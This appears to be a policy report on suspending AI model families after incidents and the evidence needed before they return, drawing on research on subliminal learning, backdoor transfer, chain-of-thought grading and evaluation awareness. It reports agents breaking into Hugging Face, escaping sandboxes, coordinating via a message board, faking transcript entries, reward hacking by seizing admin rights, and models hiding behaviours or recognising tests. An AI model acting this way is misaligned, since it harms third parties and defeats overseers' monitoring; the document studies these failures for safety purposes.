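There is good reason to use a wider boundary that covers every model sharing a base model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that prompts designed to make a base model misbehave also work on models fine-tuned from it, and work better on them than prompts designed for unrelated models. Later training may only hide a fault without removing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as typically adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

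Fine-tuning passes faults only from parent to child. If a fault first arose when a developer fine-tuned one model, the base model and its other descendants should not have it, unless they went through the same training. The developer needs to find the model where the fault first appeared and suspend it along with all its descendants. If nobody kept records, the developer has to infer the family tree from the models themselves. One approach is to find text that a suspected parent became better at predicting during its own fine-tuning, then check whether the possible child also predicts it better.

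Faults in training methods can affect a much less regular set of models. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. If training rewards or penalises what the model writes there, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. OpenAI reported in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it made this mistake with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two mini models, but not with GPT-5.5. Anthropic made a similar mistake in about 8 percent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same technical error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

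Nobody could have guessed either list from the product names. OpenAI's list covers three product lines and stops just before the next version, so OpenAI could only have compiled it from training records. The error would have been a poor reason to suspend the models, because OpenAI found no clear sign that it had made their reasoning less revealing. But the same records would be essential after an error that did cause harm.

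Shared tools can cause models with nothing else in common to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to write and check software, treats tools as a separate source of common failure, because a flaw in the instructions or connecting software can affect every model that uses them. In OpenAI's July incident, bad behaviour also spread between agents through a message board they had improvised. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Removing the board would not have been enough, since OpenAI had already wiped it once and the agents had built another.

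Some faults also appear at several companies. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had seen models escape their sandboxes in internal tests. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its own cybersecurity tests, most of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to make the same mistakes if they shared a developer or base architecture, but also if they were more accurate, so similar failures don't prove a common origin. If the trouble comes from high ability combined with widely used training methods, a boundary based on ability may work better than one based on ancestry. OpenAI's new monitoring rule already uses ability, covering every model at least as capable as Sol.

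### Can a fault pass through harmless-looking data?

Developers often use distillation, in which they train one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A student can learn mistakes that appear in the teacher's answers, and *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that an imperfect teacher passes on its errors disproportionately. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student could also acquire a trait from data that had no visible connection to that trait, which they called subliminal learning.

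*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining numbers, without telling it anything about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat when it would not have before.

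Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. A preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. This suggested that suspending all models with the same base would contain such faults.

Later experiments tested more worrying traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model cheat at computer chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on 100,000 number sequences from this teacher tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Students trained on numbers from teachers that had not been made to cheat tried to cheat in at most 7.3 percent of games.

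The same researchers trained another teacher to have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student learned from number sequences alone, yet it answered in French 23.5 percent of the time when it saw a woman's name and never when it saw a man's. Searching the training data for names or French words would not have revealed the backdoor, so a developer tracing a fault needs to know which model generated the data as well as what the data contains. Both students had an advantage over Cloud's because they learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens (pieces of text), not only from the numbers it chose.

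Researchers disagree about whether the two models must share a base. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must start from the same weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tried to transfer preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between Qwen and another model, OLMo, and failed in both directions. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found at least some transfer under every condition they tested.

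Their numbers show why smaller experiments might miss it. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 percent of students developed a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in the comparison group, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19 percent did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. On these results, the base model is still a useful boundary, although preferences can sometimes pass across it.

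The boundary looked weaker when the student wrote its own text and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next token. In this setup, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up more of the preference from the different model than from a teacher built on its own base. Developers increasingly use this kind of distillation in later training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the method can pass on misaligned behaviour as well as harmless preferences.

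We cannot infer from these experiments how often a dangerous fault spreads between commercial models. Tang and colleagues mostly used models with 160 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Their strongest results between different Pythia models, the main group they studied, often came after training that also damaged the student's language ability. The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues raised one model's preference for wolves from 8.9 to 50.4 percent, but it fell to 12.9 percent when they removed the standard opening instructions. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues found some transfer when training all the weights.

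The evidence supports testing any model that learned from a faulty teacher model, even if the two have different base models. It is too weak to justify suspending all such models without testing them, unless the fault could do enormous harm.

### Copies that a developer cannot reach

A developer cannot recall downloaded weights and may not be able to correct them either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users of an open-weight model may never install an update, and that other developers who build on the model inherit its flaws.

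*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced the use of one open model whose file format could, in principle, let an attacker run code on the computer that loaded it. On Hugging Face, 82 applications used the model, and people had fine-tuned 24 other models from it. Only four of those 24 had moved to a safer format. Security warnings were attached to the original model, so someone using a fine-tuned version could easily miss them. The flaw was in the file format, but a fault in the model's behaviour would spread through the same copies and be harder to spot.

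Customers can also copy a closed model's faults into models the developer doesn't control. Anthropic was able to cut off Fable 5 on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms as well as its own. But it could not have stopped a model that somebody else had trained on Fable 5's answers, and it might not have known that such a model existed.

In July, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Companies would not have that ability over downloaded weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues propose a precaution before release: filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. This can reduce a downloaded model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, but it cannot correct a fault that nobody notices until after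 publication.

### Weighing the harm against the cost

An invented example shows how one incident can be enough to justify suspending a model family. Suppose a model has caused serious harm, and its developer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the rest of the family shares the fault. If the family does share it, there is a 5 percent chance each week of another incident, which would do $2 billion of harm. The expected harm from keeping the family in use is therefore $70 million a week, which is more than the $50 million a week that suspension costs.

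The expected harm avoided each week is 0.7 × 0.05 × $2 billion, or $70 million. Subtracting the $50 million cost of suspension leaves a net gain of $20 million. Suspension breaks even if the chance of a shared fault is 0.5, or 0.05 if another incident would do $20 billion of harm. Officials therefore don't have to prove that the models share a fault, and they need less evidence of one when the potential harm is greater.

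Now suppose the developer can impose a narrower limit, such as turning off one tool. The limit costs $5 million a week and removes 80 percent of the risk.

| Choice | Expected harm avoided per week | Cost per week | Net gain per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full suspension | $70 million | $50 million | $20 million |
| Narrower limit | $56 million | $5 million | $51 million |

The narrower limit is clearly better. It would still be better, by $75 million to $50 million, if the developer were certain that every model had the fault. At the original probability of 0.7, full suspension is better only if the narrower limit removes less than about 36 percent of the risk. In a case like this, the developer should spend less time arguing about whether the fault is shared and more time finding out how well the limit works.

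That can be hard to establish in the first few days. Anthropic's new classifier was a narrower limit, although it made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests, but it did not exist on 12 June. Blocking 99 percent of attempts with one known technique also does not necessarily remove 99 percent of the risk, because attackers can look for another technique. A short, full suspension can therefore be right while engineers build and test something narrower.

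The calculation also treats the family as a single unit, but the chance of sharing the fault may be 0.9 for one model and 0.2 for another, and one may have far more users. The developer should repeat the calculation for each model, starting with those closest to the one that failed. METR has called for independent investigations to establish which models were involved and trace the cause, but The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The first list of models to suspend will therefore have to rely on training records and quick tests, and investigators can add or remove models later.

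### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission is the small chance of a catastrophe. Suppose that one repeat incident in a thousand would do $1 trillion of harm. That adds $1 billion to the average harm of a repeat and raises the net gain of full suspension to $55 million a week. If the narrower limit works as before on ordinary incidents but fails completely on catastrophic ones, its net gain stays at $51 million a week, so full suspension becomes the better choice.

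The inputs are also guesses. One incident is weak evidence of how often such incidents will happen. If the weekly chance of another is 2 percent instead of 5, full suspension loses $22 million a week. A developer that wants to keep selling a model can easily choose the lower figure, and a nervous official can choose the higher one. It is better to publish a range with the evidence for it and check whether the decision changes within that range.

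Finally, the people a suspension hurts are often not the people it protects. The developer loses revenue and its customers lose a service, while the next victim may be a company like Hugging Face that never agreed to the risk. Suppose the developer would bear all of the suspension's cost but only a tenth of the harm. For the developer, full suspension would then cost $50 million and avoid only $7 million of losses, and even the narrower limit would save barely more than it cost. A developer could therefore weigh its own costs and losses honestly and still leave a dangerous family running.

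### Objections to suspension

Anthropic made several of the main objections in June, including that a narrow weakness should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Many of them had presumably built their work around it. Losing it harms them, but how much depends on what else they can use. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models remained available throughout, so most customers had a weaker substitute.

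Dependence on a model can also be part of the harm. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) describes users who became emotionally dependent on GPT-4o, and links its retirement to the harm that followed. Suddenly withdrawing such a model could hurt the same people again. This risk justifies planning warnings and support in advance, but not keeping a harmful model in service indefinitely.

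Anthropic also objected that defenders use the suspended abilities every day to find and fix weaknesses in software. A suspension could leave them less protected while attackers use other tools. The best response is to exempt defenders where possible. The government eventually did this by letting selected American organisations return to Mythos 5 first, but those organisations still lost two weeks, and defenders in other countries waited longer.

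The fear that users will move to less safe rivals is more justified in some cases than in others. Anthropic had already used a similar argument to justify dropping its unconditional promise to pause development. In June, Anthropic tested eight other models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. OpenAI expects outside models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities of its July agents.

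Suspending one family achieves little if the danger is that people will misuse an ability they can get elsewhere. In the invented example, full suspension stops being worthwhile once about 29 percent of the risk moves to other models. This objection is much weaker when the model itself misbehaves. A customer who stops using a model that breaks into other companies' computers leaves that behaviour behind, unless the new model has the same fault.

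Anthropic added that applying the June standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every known safeguard has some weakness. The company is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate the severity of techniques for bypassing safeguards. It would score each technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first measure. An agreed scale would help officials avoid suspending a model over a trivial finding, but these companies sell or host the models, so someone outside the group should help set the score that triggers a suspension.

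Suspension could also give companies a motive to hide incidents. Redwood Research comes close to raising this concern when, in criticizing Anthropic's training errors, it thanks the company for reporting them and says it wants to encourage more such reports. If every reported error led automatically to a suspension, OpenAI's disclosure about chains of thought could have taken most of its models out of use over a mistake with no clear effect. Officials can reduce this motive by suspending a family only when there is evidence of serious danger, and by treating a prompt report as a reason to try a narrower limit first.

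## What should be shown before a suspended model family returns?

A Mark 39 could return to service once technicians had fitted one part, but no single part can clear a model family, so officials need a chain of evidence. Someone has to preserve the record of the incident, reproduce the failure, find its cause, repair it and test the repair under new conditions. The developer then has to confirm that every copy has the repair, bring the models back in stages and decide what would trigger another suspension. The order matters because, for example, a clean test of the repaired model is little evidence that the repair worked if nobody could make the original model fail.

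### Preserving, reproducing and explaining the failure

Evidence can disappear within hours, partly because responders have to clean up. On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, its staff disabled 311 software repositories, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and started rebuilding the affected systems. These were sensible steps, but traces of what happened on a computer are lost when it is rebuilt unless somebody copies them first.

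The agents had tampered with records too. Roughly 7 percent of the 1,300 or so transcripts that METR's investigators examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The investigators found only small experiments in fakery, but they could not rule out subtler fakes. Many transcripts also had gaps, often because an agent's workspace had reset and wiped its recent activity.

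Good evidence at this stage therefore includes logs the model could not access, the exact weights, instructions and tools in use at the time, and a safe way to run the original model in isolation. Outsiders can compare the developer's logs with other organisations' records. For instance, Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that the agents had used, which matched OpenAI's findings.

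Next, investigators need to reproduce the failure in the original model, replaying the incident enough times to measure how often the model misbehaves. If it misbehaves in 20 percent of replays, an unrepaired model would get through 30 replays cleanly only about once in 800 attempts, so 30 clean replays are strong evidence of a repair. If it misbehaves in 1 percent, an unrepaired model would pass all 30 about 74 percent of the time. OpenAI published no such rate when it replayed the failures of its long-running model, so outsiders cannot tell how much the improvement meant.

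The replays also have to include the conditions that provoke the failure. In the July tests, these included long reasoning times and the unsolved tasks. Short replays with easy tasks would probably not have shown the failure.

An explanation of the cause should count as evidence only if it predicts what will make the failure more or less common. OpenAI searched its training records and found plausible origins for the July behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to set a social media post to an exact time, but the website didn't allow it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the computer, changed the time and earned a reward. Examples like this are suggestive, but a stronger test would be to train two copies of the same earlier version, one with the rewarded episodes and one without, and compare how often each misbehaves.

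Few outsiders can check an explanation like this, because the evidence is in the developer's training records. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues in *We need 3rd party training run assessments* that testing a finished model will not be enough to detect covert scheming. It wants outside assessors to see earlier versions of the model, its training tasks and rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo intends to offer such assessments, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The July incident still supports it, because much of the evidence about the cause came from training records and would not have shown up in tests of the finished model.

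### Why is a repaired model harder to check than a new switch?

A technician can replace a bomb's arm/safe switch without changing any other part, and another technician can then test the new switch. Replacing and testing the switch did not guarantee safety, as the live battery at Yuba City showed, but engineers could look for a physical path that the current had taken around the switch.

Retraining a model changes a huge number of weights at once, and developers usually cannot identify the ones that caused the fault. The repair may remove the fault, suppress it only in familiar situations or create a different one. A new version can also do worse on behaviour that its predecessor handled well, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. A repaired model therefore has to repeat its other safety tests as well as the one it failed.

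Asking the model whether it still has the fault is not much help. *AuditBench* (2026) trained versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. It then trained them not to confess, and they admitted their behaviour less often when asked. The experimenters taught this concealment on purpose, but a developer could also teach it by accident. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes deceptive behaviour that survived safety training. In some cases, training on inputs meant to provoke the fault made the model better at recognising its trigger and hiding the problem.

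This is a good reason to include a change outside the model. If an agent has misused passwords, the developer can retrain it and also make its tools reject any password not issued for the task. Engineers can inspect and test that restriction much as they could a switch. The restriction also protects people if the retraining fails, though only against that kind of misuse.

### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

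OpenAI and Apollo Research ran into this problem in their September 2025 work on training models not to scheme. They noticed that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote things like "This looks like a test of alignment", and that recognizing a test affected how often it misbehaved.

A follow-up by the two organisations, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), traced where the habit came from. During a stage of training meant only to make o3 more capable, the share of safety tests in which it wrote about being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The researchers also tracked metagaming, their term for the broader habit of reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor a task. They compared a version from late in that stage with the released o3, which had also gone through safety training.

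In one test, o3 had to record readings that exceeded a permitted limit and had a motive to falsify them. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2 percent in the earlier version to 0.7 percent in the released one, and metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. The researchers could not tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In another test, where o3 learned that a high score would lead to the removal of some of its abilities, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and misbehaviour from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. Because the same safety training was accompanied by opposite changes in the two tests, a good result in one would have been a poor basis for returning the model to service.

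Newer models are also better at spotting tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple detector using only a model's internal activity separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7 in six models.

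But a model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Li and colleagues asked the models outright, so their result does not show what the models do unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1 percent in how readily they complied with requests, and another in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on standard tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

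The evidence therefore does not justify dismissing every good test result, but investigators should check whether the suspended model behaves differently when it is being tested. They can give it pairs of tasks that differ only in their signs of being a test, or only in whether the model is told that nobody is watching. A developer can also compare how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison and finds similar rates in all but one set of tests, but it adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

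Another approach is to train models to behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* reports that training models on invented documents about cooperating with evaluators closed 70 to 100 percent of the gap between behaviour in tests and in use in some settings. The result is promising, but a developer that relied on this training to bring back a suspended model would need evidence that the training had worked.

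### How many clean sessions are enough?

Suppose an agent has exceeded its permissions once in 10 million sessions. The best estimate of its failure rate is one in 10 million, but one event is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 failures per 10 million sessions, or from one failure in 400 million sessions to one in about 1.8 million.

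Suppose the repaired agent completes another 10 million sessions without a failure. If the true failure rate was one in 10 million and the repair did nothing, the chance of such a clean run would still be about 37 percent.

If each trial has a small chance *p* of failure, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*). This falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3, so after *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 100 million takes about 300 million trials without a failure.

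The number rises to 375 million if the monitoring system notices only 80 percent of failures. The trials also have to be independent. The two bombs at Goldsboro amounted to one trial of the safing pins, and the about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face through one message board likewise did not provide 700 separate measurements of how often such an attack begins.

Knowing the cause greatly reduces the number of trials needed to test a repair. Suppose investigators find that the agent misuses a password only when it lacks permission for its task and somebody has left a usable password within reach. From logs, they find that this situation arises in one session in 100,000. In replays of it, the original agent misuses the password 1 percent of the time, which accounts for the overall rate of one in 10 million. If the repaired agent gets through 3,000 such replays without misusing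 a password, the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is one in 1,000. Across all sessions, the rate of failures with this cause is then below one in 100 million. Establishing that with ordinary sessions would take 300 million trials.

This works only if the investigators have identified the right situation and know how often it arises. The estimate would be too low if customers began leaving more passwords within reach. It also does not cover failures with other causes, a limitation shared by the Comet's 60 modifications.

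Testers can also learn from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that scores each test query by how close it comes to producing a failure, instead of recording only whether it failed. The highest scores rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so researchers can estimate the risk in widespread use from far fewer tests. An investigator could similarly count how often the agent searches for passwords, which it probably does much more often than it uses them.

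All these calculations assume that test sessions resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write its own, to make tests more realistic. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four OpenAI models. The new models mentioned being tested about as often as models did in real use, and far less than in standard tests. Forecasts of how often a model would misbehave after release were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rate.

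The method still has serious limits as proof of a repair. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of one form of cheating per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The forecast was too low mostly because the simulation had not reproduced real conditions closely enough. The researchers expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003 percent of traffic, 300 times the imaginary agent's failure rate. The main results also left out coding agents and business customers. Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on files and websites that may have changed since the original session.

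### Reaching every copy and returning in stages

Checking that every copy has the repair is easier for models than it was for bombs, at least when the developer controls the computers. A program can compute a short code, called a hash, from a file of weights, and the hash would almost certainly change if even one weight were different. Staff can then take minutes to compare the hash on every server with the approved model's. They also need to check the instructions, filters and tool permissions, because the same weights can behave very differently when these change.

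It is harder to know that the list of copies is complete, as OpenAI's overlooked checkpoint showed in July. The list should also include smaller models trained on the suspended model's answers. Cloud companies that host the model can confirm what is running on their machines, and an outside auditor can compare their records with the developer's. A family cannot pass this step if anyone can download its old weights.

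The family should return in stages because tests will miss some problems. OpenAI drew this lesson from its long-running model, whose failures its existing tests had not caught. But a clean early stage does not make the next one safe. After 10,000 clean sessions, the failure rate could still be as high as three in 10,000. At that rate, the model would fail about 300 times if the developer then allowed a million sessions. Each stage should be small enough, or the agent's powers limited enough, that people could tolerate the failures the evidence has not yet ruled out.

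Usage matters as much as the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the chance of failure per query by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. At a rate of one failure in 100 million sessions, a service with a billion sessions a month would expect ten failures a month. That number may be acceptable if the failures are rude replies, but not if they are intrusions into a hospital's computers.

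Before the first customers return, the developer also has to decide what would trigger another stop. The trigger should be an event staff can observe, such as an agent using a password nobody gave it, rather than something as vague as "serious concern". On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had an alert but let the test continue. If the rule had been to stop by default, they would have had to justify continuing. OpenAI has since said it is working on a system to end a test automatically if the staff on call do not respond, and that it will define which behaviours require which response. Stopping by default will sometimes interrupt harmless work, so staff also need a quick way to restart it.

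### Rollback, repair or retirement?

A developer does not have to bring back the repaired model. It can restore an earlier one or retire the family for good.

| Exit | What the developer has to show | When it works best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The earlier model lacks the fault | The fault arose in a recent update | Both versions have the fault |
| Return after repair | The repair works and has not caused new faults | The cause is known and the model is hard to replace | The repair only hides the fault |
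| Retirement | Every copy has stopped | Proof of a repair would cost more than the model is worth | Users move to something worse |

A rollback is often the best temporary answer because the earlier model has a record in real use. If it has completed 300 million sessions without the failure, and monitoring would have caught one, the developer has evidence that tests before release could hardly provide. A much shorter record is less reassuring. Staff should also test the earlier model on the replays that made the newer one fail, in case it has the same fault but rarely met the conditions that expose it.

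Retiring a model requires no proof that it is safe, so retirement is attractive when a replacement is close, as one was when OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra. But retirement does not fix the training data or methods that produced the fault. The successor should face the same tests, and the developer should store the old weights securely so that investigators can compare the two models.

Returning a model family to service after repair requires the most evidence. It makes sense mainly when the model can do something valuable that no safer model can, or when so many people rely on it that a long suspension would cause serious harm.

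### Should the conditions be fixed in advance?

The Mark 39's condition for return was clear from the start. An equally clear condition would help with AI models, because the people who judge a repair often want the model back. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", but it did not publish how much evidence would be enough. It may have applied a demanding standard before restarting the run, but outsiders cannot tell whether it met that standard or lowered it.

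Williams and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses and froze their forecasts before looking at the results for GPT-5.4. One hypothesis was that their method would beat simply assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. The results did not support this, and the researchers had to report the failure alongside their successes. Without committing in advance, they could have reported only the measures on which the method did well.

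However, criteria written before anyone understands the incident may address the wrong problem. In early July, OpenAI closed the known weaknesses, which was the obvious condition for restarting its cybersecurity tests, but the agents soon found another way out. A model may also pass a fixed test while still having the fault, either because the developer trained it until it passed or because it recognised the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovarik, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests have to allow for AI systems that understand their situation and reason strategically.

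Some conditions can be set before any incident, including the order of the stages, who decides, which outsiders must check the evidence and what failure rate is tolerable for each level of harm. Investigators should choose the specific tests once they understand the cause, and write them down before anyone tries them on the repaired model. Outsiders should keep some of the tests secret from the developer. Officials should be free to add conditions if later evidence reveals another danger, but they should not drop one without explaining why in public. This leaves room for judgement when little is known, while making it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result.

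### A return plan for an imaginary agent

In one example, a customer asked an agent to update some software, but the agent lacked permission for one server. It found an administrator's password in an old log and used it to finish the job. The developer suspended the agent and two related models that shared its later training. Investigators suspect the cause was training tasks that rewarded agents for getting past restrictions. The tolerable failure rate, set before the incident, is one in 100 million sessions.

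| Stage | Pass | Fail | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve evidence | Investigators have complete logs of the incident and can run the original agent in isolation | Logs are missing or the original agent is unavailable; the suspension continues | Outside investigator |
| 2. Reproduce the failure | The original agent misuses a password at least 10 times in 2,000 replays | Fewer than 10; investigators change the conditions and try again | Outside investigator |
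| 3. Find the cause | A copy trained without the suspect tasks misuses passwords at least 80 percent less often, as predicted in writing | A smaller drop; the search for a cause continues | Assessors with access to training records |
| 4. Repair | The retrained agent does no worse on other safety tests, and its tools reject all 500 passwords that nobody issued for the task | The tools accept one password, or another safety result gets worse | Developer's safety staff, then outside testers |
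| 5. Test under changed conditions | At most one misuse in 4,750 new trials, and no more searching for passwords when a session looks real | Two misuses, or more searching in realistic sessions; back to stage 3 | Outside testers, using secret tests |
| 6. Confirm every copy | Every server's fingerprint and settings match the approved version, and old versions cannot start | One unexplained copy | Cloud hosts and an auditor |
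| 7. Return in stages | No misuse in 10,000 internal sessions, then 1 million limited customer sessions, then 30 million monitored sessions | One confirmed misuse; all three models stop | Developer, with reports to a public authority |
| 8. Set the trigger for a new stop | In a surprise drill before customers return, staff stop every copy within five minutes | One copy keeps running | Public authority |

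In stage 5, the testers turn off the new password restriction to see what the agent itself does. They allow one misuse because a rule of no failures in 3,000 trials would often reject a good repair. If the repaired agent's true misuse rate were one in 10,000, well within the limit, it would fail that rule about 26 percent of the time. With one failure allowed in 4,750 trials, it would fail only about 8 percent of the time, and passing would still put the 95 percent upper bound on its misuse rate just below one in 1,000. The testers have to choose this rule beforehand, because if they could add trials after a bad result, they could keep going until the agent happened to pass.

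The 30 million monitored sessions in stage 7 test the investigators' explanation. An unrepaired agent that failed once in 10 million sessions would have only about a 5 percent chance of completing them without a failure. But an agent at the tolerable limit would have about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once, so one failure would not prove the repair was useless. The three models would still stop while investigators looked for the cause, because the failure might have come from a route the targeted tests had missed. If a second repair also failed, the developer would retire all three.
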